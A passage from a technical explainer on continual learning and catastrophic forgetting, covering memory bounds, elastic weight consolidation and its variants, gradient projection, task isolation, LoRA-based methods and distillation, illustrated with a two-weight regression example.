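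G is symmetric, so it has three different entries here, and with b the learner stores five numbers. Each example takes three numbers. The summary is larger than the data after task A and slightly smaller after task B (five numbers against six). After a thousand examples, the data would take 3,000 numbers and the summary still takes five. For a model with d weights, the summary takes d(d + 3)/2 numbers, so it starts to save space at about d/2 examples. That is 501,500 numbers for 1,000 weights and about 500 billion for a million weights. At 32 bits each, 500 billion numbers take 2 terabytes, while the million weights themselves take 4 megabytes.

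After task A, the summary also reveals the example. If the learner knows there was only one, G and b fit only the input (1, 1) with target 2 or the input (−1, −1) with target −2. As with class averages, such sums can satisfy the hidden-data assumption when they cover thousands of patients, but not when they cover only one.

In *PMF-CL*, Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) turn this into a general definition. A task's minimal sufficient information is the smallest set of numbers that determines its loss at every weight setting, up to a constant. For linear regression, they show that memory of order d² is enough for any number of tasks, and that the learner reaches the joint solution whatever order the tasks come in. If the tasks conflict, so that no weights are best for all of them, the learner finds a Pareto-optimal compromise, meaning that no other weights would do better on one task without doing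 worse on another. Nair and colleagues extend the method to losses that stay below a known quadratic curve around each task's minimum, but the guarantee is then only as good as the curve's fit. They concede that in the worst case the minimal information might be the entire dataset.

### The posterior as memory

Bayesian statistics gives a version of the same idea that isn't limited to linear models. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and the posterior p(θ | D) is the distribution after seeing data D. Bayes' rule obtains the posterior by multiplying the prior by p(D | θ), the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the data, and rescaling. If the datasets are independent of each other once θ is known, their probabilities multiply, and so

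p(θ | D₁:ₜ) ∝ p(Dₜ | θ) p(θ | D₁:ₜ₋₁)

where D₁:ₜ means all the data up to task t and ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The posterior from the earlier tasks serves as the prior for the next one, and the learner needs nothing else from the old data.

This identity is exact, but it assumes that a single θ accounts for every task and that the old and new data are independent given θ. If some patients appear in both hospitals' records, the recursion counts their evidence twice. If the right weights drift over time, it combines old and new evidence as if both were about the same weights.

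For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian, and storing it amounts to storing G and b. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the prior is very loose, centred on zero with variance 100 for each weight. After task A, the posterior mean is close to (1, 1). The posterior is narrow for the sum of the weights and very wide for their difference, because A's example constrains only the sum. Task B then lowers θ₁, and θ₂ rises to keep the sum near 2, so the mean moves to about (0.02, 1.96), slightly short of (0, 2) because of the prior. The posterior's width records which directions are still undetermined, and plain gradient descent discards this information.

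The linear case works because adding two quadratic functions gives another quadratic. The loss of a neural network has no such fixed form. Consider a single rectified unit, a common building block of networks, with output max(0, x − θ). On an example with input x and target y, the loss varies with θ below x and stays at ½y² above it. At θ = x the slope jumps from y to 0. If the inputs differ and no target is zero, the total loss has one kink per example, whose position gives the input and whose size gives the target. An exact record of the total loss would therefore contain all the data, and so would the exact posterior, which depends on the loss at every θ.

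*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) treats a posterior as a parameter with infinitely many dimensions. The exact posterior of a deep network can't be stored, and in cases like the rectified unit, storing it would also violate the assumption that past data is unavailable. Practical methods therefore store an approximation.

### Keeping every solution

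A learner doesn't need to remember the whole loss function if the same weights solve every task. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, assume that all tasks share at least one global minimiser, a weight setting that achieves the lowest possible loss on each of them. Their learner stores every weight setting that is optimal for all tasks so far. When a new task arrives, it keeps only the stored settings with the lowest loss on that task. If the assumption holds, the remaining settings are exactly those that are optimal for every task, old and new, so the learner never forgets.

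After task A, the set of solutions is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. The learner can store it as a point, (1, 1), and a direction, (1, −1). On task B it searches only among weights of the form (1 + s, 1 − s), whose output on B is 1 + s. The target is 0, so s = −1 and the weights are (0, 2). No directions remain, so from then on the learner stores only the point. In linear regression the stored state never grows, because each task can only remove directions.

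Peng and colleagues also work through matrix factorisation, where the learner looks for a small set of basis vectors from which it can rebuild all the data. The stored basis grows by one vector for each independent direction in the new data that the old basis doesn't cover, so a hundred tasks that repeat each other take no more room than one.

The ideal learner depends heavily on the assumption that tasks share a minimiser, though. If B instead has A's input, (1, 1), and target 0, the two tasks' solutions form parallel lines, so no parameters solve both. The ideal learner stays on A's line and has a loss of 2 on the new task however long it trains. Joint training would reach θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, with a loss of 0.5 on each task, and so would a learner that stored G and b. Peng and colleagues describe this failure and note that it also affects several practical methods that approximate their learner.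 Nair and colleagues object that real tasks rarely share a minimiser. Even when they do, current methods cannot compute the full set of minimisers for a deep network, which is why Peng and colleagues call their learner ideal.

### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch and colleagues ask what any learner would need in order never to forget. Their learner follows the update rule Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ), where the carried state Sₜ consists of weights and additional information. The learner has forgotten a task if its weights fail a criterion chosen in advance, such as an average loss below some ε. An optimal learner's weights must meet the criterion for every task so far, after each task, for any sequence of tasks from an allowed collection.

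No learner can meet this definition as written if two of the allowed tasks have no passing weights in common. The proofs make sense if an optimal learner returns weights that pass every task when such weights exist, and otherwise reports that there are none.

Such a learner must find a point in both the set that passed all the old tasks and the set that passes the new one, so it can also decide whether the two sets overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues cite results showing that this decision is NP-complete for certain families of geometric shapes, and conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard whenever the passing sets include all such shapes. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

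This result has less to do with hidden data than the paper's title suggests. Having all the old data would not remove the difficulty, because joint training has to find a point in the same overlap. The paper's illustration is also doubtful. It uses a linear model that must come within ε of every target, so each example imposes just two linear inequalities on the weights. Linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them, or show that none exist, in polynomial time.

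Worst-case hardness also does not imply hardness on the tasks people care about. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) observe in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that learning theory had long predicted intractability for problems on which deep networks trained by gradient descent later did very well. Peng and colleagues point out that their assumption of a shared minimiser avoids the question, because the learner does not have to decide whether a common solution exists.

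The theorem about memory shows that an optimal learner without access to past data must carry enough to tell which weights have passed every task so far. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. To see why it is needed, suppose that two histories leave the learner in the same state, but some weights θ pass every task in the first history and fail one in the second. If the next task is one that only θ passes, the right answer is θ after the first history and "none" after the second. But the learner has the same state and reads the same new data in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. If no allowed task can distinguish between two weight settings, remembering one of them is enough. Peng and colleagues make essentially the same argument for exact minimisers.

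A perfect memory in this sense stores the solutions to a task and need not contain any data. For task A, it is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. An example with input (3, 3) and target 6 would give the same line, so the line doesn't reveal which example the learner saw.

The requirement also arises because the learner doesn't know which tasks will follow. If B were the only task that could come after A, a learner designed for that sequence would only need to keep the point (0, 2). The more varied the possible future tasks, the more old solutions the learner has to keep available. Korte and colleagues note that results of this kind also take the division into tasks as given.

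Knoblauch and colleagues believe their theorem explains why replay had proved more reliable than penalties on weight changes in comparisons up to 2019. This explanation fits the comparisons but doesn't follow from the theorem. A buffer of a few old examples isn't a perfect memory either. In linear regression, the sums G and b are a perfect memory, and the learner can apply them as a penalty on the weights.

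### Counting the bits

The theorem on perfect memory does not specify how much memory is needed. Chen and colleagues derive an amount in a model where a task is a distribution over points labeled 0 or 1, and each point takes b bits to write down. The learner knows a class of candidate rules, at least one of which labels every task correctly. The VC dimension of the class, d, measures its richness as the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible combination. The learner may draw any number of examples during each of k tasks, and its memory is measured only by the bits it carries from one task to the next. At the end, its error on each task must be at most ε.

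Writing down one rule from the class takes about db bits. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some classes, any learner that goes through the tasks once needs memory of order kdb/ε, even if it may output a rule from outside the class. With k = 100 tasks and an allowed error of ε = 1%, that is 10,000 times the space for a single correct rule, ignoring constant factors. It is also roughly the space needed to store enough examples to relearn every task, since about d/ε examples are enough to learn one. On these classes, then, no summary of the data can save much memory over storing those examples.

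The proof uses a sequence of tasks in which old details become important only at the end. In simplified form, each of the first k tasks contains d special points, all with label 1, so a learner that always answers 1 makes no mistakes on them. The last task returns to the region of one earlier task and gives many of the surrounding points the label 0. To answer correctly there, the learner must know which points in that region were special. Because it could not tell in advance which of the k regions would matter, it must have stored the special points for all of them. It can't memorise the points with label 0 instead, because the construction includes too many. A model that has performed perfectly on every task so far may therefore lack the information it needs for the next one.

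Chen and colleagues prove only that some classes are hard, so linear regression doesn't contradict this bound. They also cite an earlier bound of order d² for learning linear predictors from a stream, which grows at the same rate as the size of the table G.

A learner needs much less memory if it can see the tasks more than once. Chen and colleagues describe one that makes c passes over the sequence and uses about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, apart from smaller factors. With roughly 4 log(k/ε) passes, or 37 for 100 tasks and 1% error, it needs little more memory than a single task requires. On each pass it finds a new rule, giving more weight to points that its earlier rules got wrong. After the last pass, it answers by majority vote of these rules. A learner that has to settle on one rule from the class needs exponentially more passes. Repeated passes are possible for a robot that keeps returning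 to the same rooms, but not for a hospital that no longer has its old records.

### What the weights alone retain

These lower bounds apply to task sequences built to be difficult. If tasks arrive in random order and share a solution, a linear model that keeps only its weights from one task to the next forgets less and less as the sequence gets longer.

When gradient descent trains such a model to convergence on a task, it moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the task. In the example, the step from (1, 1) to (0, 1) is the shortest route to the line θ₁ = 0. Let w* be weights that solve every task. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step reduces the squared distance to w* by the squared length of the step. The squared lengths therefore can't add up to more than the initial squared distance, however many tasks arrive, so the steps must become short on average. A short step on a new task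 means the model had almost solved it already.

This argument covers the average over the whole sequence. Proving something similar for the final weights was much harder. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) showed that forgetting after k tasks in random order is at most of order 1/k^¼, however many weights the model has. At that rate, reducing the bound to a hundredth of its initial value takes 100 million tasks, compared with 100 tasks at a rate of 1/k.

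*How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proves the rate of 1/k for a method Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. The method solves a system of equations by moving to the nearest solution of one equation at a time, and sequential training does the same with tasks in place of equations. Gemini Deep Think found a connection to a branch of functional analysis but left the argument incomplete, and ChatGPT Pro then produced a full elementary proof.

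Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, reach the same rate by a different route and state it for forgetting. For a linear regression model that starts from zero weights and trains to convergence on each task,

expected forgetting after k tasks ≤ 10R²‖w*‖²/k

Forgetting here is the average loss over the tasks seen so far, each of which had zero loss just after the model trained on it. The bound holds when the tasks are independent random draws from one distribution and some w* solves them all. ‖w*‖ is the length of that shared solution, and R limits how much any task's inputs can magnify a change in the weights. Schliserman and Koren prove a similar bound, with an extra logarithmic factor, for weakly regularised linear classifiers when one classifier can separate the data in every task.

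If the two-weight model trains on A or B at each step, chosen by coin toss, then R² = 2 and ‖w*‖² = 4, and the bound is 80/k. The untrained model's average loss on the two tasks is 1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 80 tasks. Actual forgetting falls much faster, because the remaining error halves each time the model returns to A and then B. The bound is loose here because it must also hold for collections so large that no task ever repeats.

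*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) had already achieved a rate of 1/k by strengthening the regularisation from task to task. It also gives 1/k as the best rate any continual learning scheme can guarantee. That limit must concern the loss over the whole collection, including tasks not yet drawn, since a learner that stores G and b has no loss on the tasks it has seen.

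These guarantees require random order, as the worst-case sequences in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* show. Orders that put dissimilar tasks next to each other are not a safe substitute. They reduced the loss faster than random orders in the experiments in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025), but on some specially built collections, when each task appears only once, the loss never approaches zero however many tasks there are.

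The shared solution matters just as much. If A alternates with the earlier contradictory task, which has the same input but target 0, the model always fits the most recent task and has a loss of 2 on the other, no matter how long the sequence runs.

Even where the bound applies, it limits only the average loss. If the average falls as 1/k, the total loss across all k tasks can stay constant as k grows, and a single task could account for most of it. After a thousand tasks, predictions for one hospital's patients could be much worse than before even though the average loss is small, and the learner has no way to check this without that hospital's data.

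## Protecting the weights that earlier tasks relied on

A curvature table like G would be too large to store for a deep network, and it would describe the old loss correctly only near the old solution. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps just the diagonal of such a table, one importance value per weight. Later training includes a penalty that grows when important weights change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), and it remains the standard example of an importance penalty.

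### From curvature to a penalty

Suppose training on task A has ended at weights θ*, where the loss L_A has a minimum. Near that point, a Taylor expansion gives

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. For linear regression, H is the table G and the formula is exact.

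Second derivatives are expensive to compute for a deep network, so EWC replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, F. This treats the model's output as a probability distribution over answers. The diagonal entry for weight i is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ)/∂θᵢ)²], evaluated at θ*

where the average runs over old inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model's own predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for the substitution. Near a minimum F equals the second derivative of the loss, it takes only first derivatives to compute, and it can't be negative, so the penalty never rewards a change. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the derivation more fully and adds that the match with H assumes near-perfect predictions on task A.

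The last simplification drops every entry of F off the diagonal. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The learner has to compute F before A's data disappear. After the last training step on A, it goes through the data (or a sample) once more, averages the squared derivatives, and stores the averages with a copy of θ*. During task B it holds three numbers per weight: the current value, the old value and the importance. This is why EWC took about three times the space of the network in the storage comparison on CIFAR-100.

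### What the diagonal leaves out

In the two-weight example, training on A ends at (1, 1), and the curvature matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. With noise of variance 1, the Fisher matrix is the same. If the learner keeps the full matrix, the penalty is half the square of the change in θ₁ + θ₂. Lowering θ₁ to 0 and raising θ₂ to 2 leaves the sum unchanged and adds no penalty, so training on B ends at (0, 2), with zero loss on both tasks.

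The diagonal version charges for each weight separately. With λ = 1, training on B minimises

½θ₁² + ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)²

and ends at (0.5, 1), with a loss of 0.125 on each task. The total of 0.25 is half of what the unprotected learner ended with, but the two tasks have a perfect solution in common, and the lossy summary has created a conflict between them. Raising λ to 9 moves θ₁ to 0.9, which cuts the loss on A to 0.005 and raises the loss on B to 0.405. No value of λ brings both to zero. B's loss doesn't depend on θ₂ and the penalty is lowest at θ₂ = 1, so θ₂ never moves. The off-diagonal entry recorded that a rise in θ₂ can make up for a fall in θ₁, and EWC has thrown that entry away.

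Synaptic intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses use the same kind of penalty but measure importance differently. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) computes importance during training instead of after it. At each step, a weight's gradient multiplied by its movement approximates the resulting change in loss. Summed over training, these products give the weight's share of the total improvement, ω. The weight's importance is ω/(Δ² + ξ), where Δ is the net distance it moved and ξ is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. On task A, the loss falls from 2 to 0. Each weight contributes 1 to that drop and moves a distance of 1, so both importances are close to 1.

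*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) measures how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. This needs no labels and works on any inputs after training. Someone who receives a trained model without its data could therefore estimate importance on their own inputs, although the result would show which weights matter for those inputs, not the original ones. In the example, the output θ₁ + θ₂ is equally sensitive to both weights. Both methods penalise each weight separately, so they also leave θ₂ at 1 and can't reach (0, 2).

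### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where every task uses the same handwritten digits but shuffles their pixels in a different fixed order. With plain gradient descent, the network quickly forgot the first task once training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When the penalty was scaled by each weight's importance, the network learned a series of permutations and its error rate rose only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed on permuted and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

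The DeepMind team also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, with the score on each game capped at 1, or human level. Without EWC's penalty, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10. With it, the agent learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate agents would have. The agent also had help from returning to the same games several times, keeping a store of recent experience for each game it recognised, and having a few weights reserved for each game. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty helps, but a poor test of learning when old data never come back.

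### Small importance values and large changes

The quadratic can be badly wrong far from θ*. A classifier with one weight might give the correct label for an old example a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 5 the probability is 99.3%, and F is about 0.0066. If a new task pushes θ to −5, the quadratic predicts that the loss on the old example will rise by 0.33. It actually rises by 5, about 15 times as much.

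Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they added random noise to the weights of an Atari agent. Noise that spared the weights with high importance values did less damage than uniform noise, so the values were informative. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to F, did as much damage as the noise that spared high-importance weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

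Many implementations add to this by computing F from only the correct label in the data, rather than averaging over the answers the model might give. This shortcut is called the empirical Fisher. In the one-weight classifier, it lowers the importance from 0.0066 to 0.000045 and the predicted rise in loss from 0.33 to 0.002. In the two-weight example, the model fits A exactly, so the gradient for the recorded answer is zero and both importances are zero. The penalty is then zero too, and training on B ends at (0, 1), as it does with no protection.

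van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing F. Two popular software libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. On a version of CIFAR-10 with five tasks and known task identity, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 84.6% with the exact calculation on only 500 examples, and 83.4% with the batch method. Without EWC it was 69.5%. Any version was much better than none, but on Split MNIST the best λ for the batch method was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Published settings are therefore hard to compare. The Atari agent used λ = 400, while *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) sets λ to 0.5 for its EWC baseline.

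*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) attributes much of EWC's poor record to vanishing importance. Its correction reverses the sign of the model's output scores while computing F, so that a confident correct answer produces large gradients, as a confident mistake normally would. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten equal tasks, this raised final accuracy from 10.6% to 29.4%. Memory Aware Synapses also avoids the vanishing gradients and reached 23.4%, but it overestimates the importance of some weights. A strongly negative score for a wrong class makes the weights that produce it look important, even though protecting them does little for the old task.

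Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, divides each old example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient, so well-fitted examples count as much as poorly fitted ones. With settings chosen on separate validation data, this improved accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of 200 kinds of object, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.1. This is a more believable estimate of how much the correction helps a well-tuned system than Liu and Chang's much larger gain, which comes from networks trained from scratch and code built on PyCIL, so a weak baseline may account for part of it. If the model fits an example exactly, Wiest's correction has no gradient to rescale, and the example still contributes nothing.

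### Importance goes out of date

Even a correct F describes the network only as it was at the end of the old task. For example, suppose a two-layer network outputs θ₁θ₂x, and training on an old task with input 1 and target 0 ended at (0, 0). Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0, so both have zero importance. If a later task moves θ₁ to 3, changing θ₂ by 1 changes the output on the old input by 3, but the stored importance of θ₂ is still zero. Recomputing F would correct this, but that requires the old inputs. Huszár describes how a learner that can revisit an old dataset could use it to refine the approximation after later tasks.

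With three or more tasks, the learner also has to combine its approximations of the earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár showed that this counts early data twice. Suppose a model's output is a single weight θ, and three tasks have the targets 0, 3 and 6. Joint training gives the average, 3. Training in sequence with a penalty of strength 1 gives θ = 0 after the first task and θ = 1.5 after the second. On the third task, a single penalty centred on 1.5, with the two earlier importances added together, gives 3, the same as joint training. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 1.5 give 2.5, because the value 1.5 already reflects the first task.

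Huszár notes that a larger λ for later tasks can offset this bias, so experiments that tune λ might never reveal it. The DeepMind team replied in 2018 with *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. The single penalty also has a practical advantage, since its storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Online EWC, a common variant, keeps one running total of importance and lets the contributions of old tasks decay.

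A single penalty adds the importance values correctly but can't fix errors in them. Each new quadratic approximation starts from weights that are a compromise based on earlier approximations, so in a network, an error in the first approximation carries over into all the later ones.

### Moving only in harmless directions

Projection methods keep the information about directions that a diagonal penalty discards. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradients of the model's output (not its loss) on old examples. Changing the weights at right angles to these gradients leaves the output on those examples unchanged, at least for small steps. On a new task, the learner computes the usual step, subtracts the part that lies along the stored gradients, and applies the rest.

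The model's output on A is θ₁ + θ₂, so the stored direction is (1, 1). Plain gradient descent on B would move the weights along (−1, 0). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (−½, ½), so θ₂ rises as fast as θ₁ falls. The weights move from (1, 1) to (0, 2), and the loss on A stays at zero throughout. The ideal learner described earlier takes the same path.

The direction (1, 1) is also A's input. In a linear model, the output gradient equals the input, so storing one direction per example also stores the example's input, though not its target. For deep networks, storage space is the bigger problem, because each direction takes as much space as a copy of the whole network.

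Gradient projection memory, a method from 2021, works with the inputs to each layer instead. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so a change to the matrix that gives zero on old inputs leaves the layer's old outputs the same. After each task, the method passes a sample of the data through the network, collects the inputs to each layer, and stores the few directions that account for most of their variation. Each direction has far fewer entries than the network has weights. If the directions covered the old inputs completely, changes that give zero on them would keep the network's old outputs fixed however far the weights moved from θ*. In practice the method leaves out the minor directions, which allows small errors along them.

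Every protected direction leaves less room for learning. After B, the two-weight model has to protect (1, 1) and (1, 0), which together span every direction the two weights can move. Suppose task C has input (0, 1) and target 1. The model outputs 2, for a loss of 0.5, and projection reduces every step to zero, so the model can't learn C. Joint training on all three tasks would reach weights of (⅓, 1⅓), with a loss of about 0.056 on each task. Larger networks have far more directions available, and similar tasks share many of them, but strict projection still doesn't allow a small loss on an old task, even when that would make a large gain on a new one possible.

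Gradient episodic memory is less strict. It computes the gradient on stored examples of each old task and alters a step only when the new task's gradient points against one of those gradients. This leaves more room to learn, but the method needs real past examples. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) combines projection with Fisher information and also keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

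### Separate weights for separate tasks

A network cannot forget an old task if later training never changes the weights that task uses. Hou and colleagues give three standard examples of this approach. PackNet trains on a task, removes the least useful weights, freezes the rest and retrains the removed ones on the next task. Hard Attention to the Task learns a mask for each task that selects which parts of the network the task may use. Progressive networks freeze the whole existing network and add new capacity for every task.

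Methods that freeze weights need no quadratic approximation, because frozen weights always give the same output for the same input. However, these methods either run out of free weights or keep growing. If each task in PackNet takes half of the weights that are still free, only 3% remain after five tasks. Progressive networks don't run out because they add a new network for each task, but each one also takes input from all the earlier ones, so 20 tasks require 20 networks and 190 sets of connections between them.

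Most isolation methods also require knowing which task an input belongs to. Suppose the two-weight model learns A with θ₁ held at zero, so that θ₂ becomes 2. It then learns a new task with input (1, 0) and target 5 by changing only θ₁. The weights are now (5, 2), and with both active, the output on A's input is 7 instead of 2. The system has to switch θ₁ off for inputs from A, so it needs to be given a task label or infer one. Inferring the label was easy enough in the Atari experiments, where giving the agent the true label improved its scores only modestly. It is much harder when the tasks are different groups of classes from the same collection of photographs.

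### Long sequences and pretrained models

EWC does badly on long class-incremental sequences when the network starts from random weights. When Liu and Chang split CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 and 20 equal tasks, its final accuracy was 17.8%, 10.6% and 5.5%, respectively. With 20 tasks, a model that classified only the last five classes correctly would score 5%. Part of this failure occurs because the network must distinguish between classes that never appeared together in training, which no penalty on changing old weights addresses directly.

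Results are much better with a pretrained model. Most recent studies adapt such models through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and learns a change to it as the product of two much smaller matrices. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply EWC to the product, because the same change in one small matrix can have very different effects depending on the other. After each task, they add the product to the main weights and start a new pair of small matrices. They tested this on an image model pretrained on ImageNet-21K and compared it with SD-LoRA, which keeps separate low-rank updates for each task.

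| Benchmark | Method | Final accuracy, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA without protection | 87.2% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA with EWC | 90.0% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SD-LoRA | 89.2% | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-R | LoRA without protection | 70.2% | 64.9% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-R | LoRA with EWC | 76.4% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet-R | SD-LoRA | 74.9% | 72.9% | 72.3% |

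EWC's advantage over unprotected training grows with the length of the sequence, from 2.8 to 10.7 points on CIFAR-100 and from 6.2 to 14.0 on ImageNet-R. It also used about 24 gigabytes of memory during training, compared with 37 for SD-LoRA, and its storage stays constant as tasks accumulate. However, the high scores come mostly from pretraining. With ten tasks, the unprotected pretrained model reached 83% on CIFAR-100, while EWC from random weights reached 10.6%. Zheng and colleagues say that their importance estimates become less accurate as the sequence grows. They say rehearsing old examples while estimating F would help, but a learner without past data can't do that.

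Evidence from language models is less consistent. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 or 9 billion weights on sequences of tasks and averaged the final scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, EWC raised the score of Gemma-2 9B from 0.379 to 0.524, close to the 0.534 from replaying 2% of each old dataset. Llama-3.1 8B forgot much less on the same tasks, and EWC raised its score only from 0.556 to 0.564. On ten biomedical tasks, Gemma scored 0.477 with EWC and 0.482 without it. The researchers had reused λ from TRACE, so a better choice might have helped, but choosing λ is difficult without old data to test on.

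Ning and colleagues attribute part of the problem to protecting individual weights, since each weight in a language model contributes to many unrelated concepts. They found that protecting the weights important for one task restricted the internal features other tasks used 91% to 96% as strongly as that task's own. Their alternative protects features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The version that stores no old data keeps a 197-kilobyte mask per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. Its score of 0.539 on TRACE with Gemma is within the variation between EWC's training runs, so the storage saving is clearer than the gain in retention.

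O-LoRA did better than EWC in all three of these comparisons, and reached 0.627 on TRACE with Gemma. It gives each task its own low-rank update and keeps the updates at right angles to each other, which combines isolation with the idea behind projection. Each update had rank 32, so it could use 32 independent directions. The eight tasks used 256 directions in total, the same number that the other methods shared among all tasks, so O-LoRA was no larger at the end of this sequence, but a hundred tasks would need 3,200. Most weight matrices in Gemma-2 9B take 3,584 inputs, which leaves room for at most 112 such updates before they have to overlap.

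Importance penalties fail on their own over 100 tasks. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, without storing examples or providing task labels, then tested it on the same questions. Averaged over three datasets, the model retained 1.2% of the answers without protection, 8.1% with the best single method and 34.9% with the best combination. To save computation, the researchers dropped the weakest of 90 configurations after 10, 20 and 50 tasks, and no configuration that used only one method, such as EWC or synaptic intelligence, reached the 50-task stage. Memorising arbitrary facts is an unusually hard test, because the answers to one task rarely help with another. The best combination included an importance penalty, but the largest gains came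 from merging each low-rank update into the main weights and from training on text generated by the previous version of the model.

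## Using the old model in place of the old data

In the test with 100 sets of questions, some of the largest gains came from text generated by the previous version of the model. Because a trained model gives an output for any input, a learner that has lost the old data can keep a frozen copy of the old model and train the new one to reproduce its outputs, which is known as distillation. Unlike an importance penalty, which limits how far the weights move, distillation allows any change to the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. The learner still needs inputs to give the old model, and most of the methods below differ in where they get them.

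### Old outputs on new inputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used the inputs that a learner always has, those of the new task. Their image classifiers have a separate output layer for each task on top of shared layers. To add a task, the learner does the following:

1. It runs every new image through the old network and records the probabilities of the old classes.
2. It adds an output layer for the new classes and trains that layer alone.
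3. It trains all the weights together on the new labels and the recorded probabilities.

In the last step, the loss for one image is

L = −log p(y) − λ Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

where p(y) is the current probability of the correct new class, and qᵢ and pᵢ are the recorded and current probabilities of old class i. Before comparing these, the method takes the square root of each old-class probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.91 and 0.09, so the small ones, which show which classes resemble each other, count for more. Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most experiments and added a small penalty on the size of the weights.

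They started from networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scenes, and added smaller tasks.

| Old task and new task | Old-task accuracy at the start | After fine-tuning | After Learning without Forgetting | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then indoor scenes | 57.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| Places365, then bird species | 51.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 50.2% |
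| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Distillation prevented almost two thirds of the loss when the new task was indoor scenes, but just over a quarter when it was handwritten digits. The network's outputs on digits contain little information about how it classifies photographs. On the new tasks, distillation scored 0.8 points above fine-tuning for scenes, 1.0 below for birds, and the same for digits.

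The results in the table are for AlexNet, a fairly small network. On the larger VGG network, adding the bird task cut ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 60.6%, while joint training kept it at 68.6%. "Active Long Term Memory Networks" (A-LTM), which proposed a nearly identical method in the same period, concluded that retaining old abilities requires old data. Its experiments started from small datasets and added large ones. Li and Hoiem did the reverse, and they think this difference explains most of the disagreement.

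In the two-weight example, the only input available on task B is (1, 0). The old weights (1, 1) output 1 for this input, but B's label is 0. With distillation at strength 1, training minimises ½θ₁² + ½(θ₁ − 1)² and ends at (0.5, 1), with a loss of 0.125 on each task, just as EWC did. A stronger distillation term only pulls θ₁ back towards 1. Separate output layers would avoid the conflict between the label and the old output, but the input (1, 0) would still give no information about θ₂.

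The match with EWC has a simple explanation. For a linear model with squared loss, distilling on an input x adds the term

½(θ − θ*)ᵀxxᵀ(θ − θ*)

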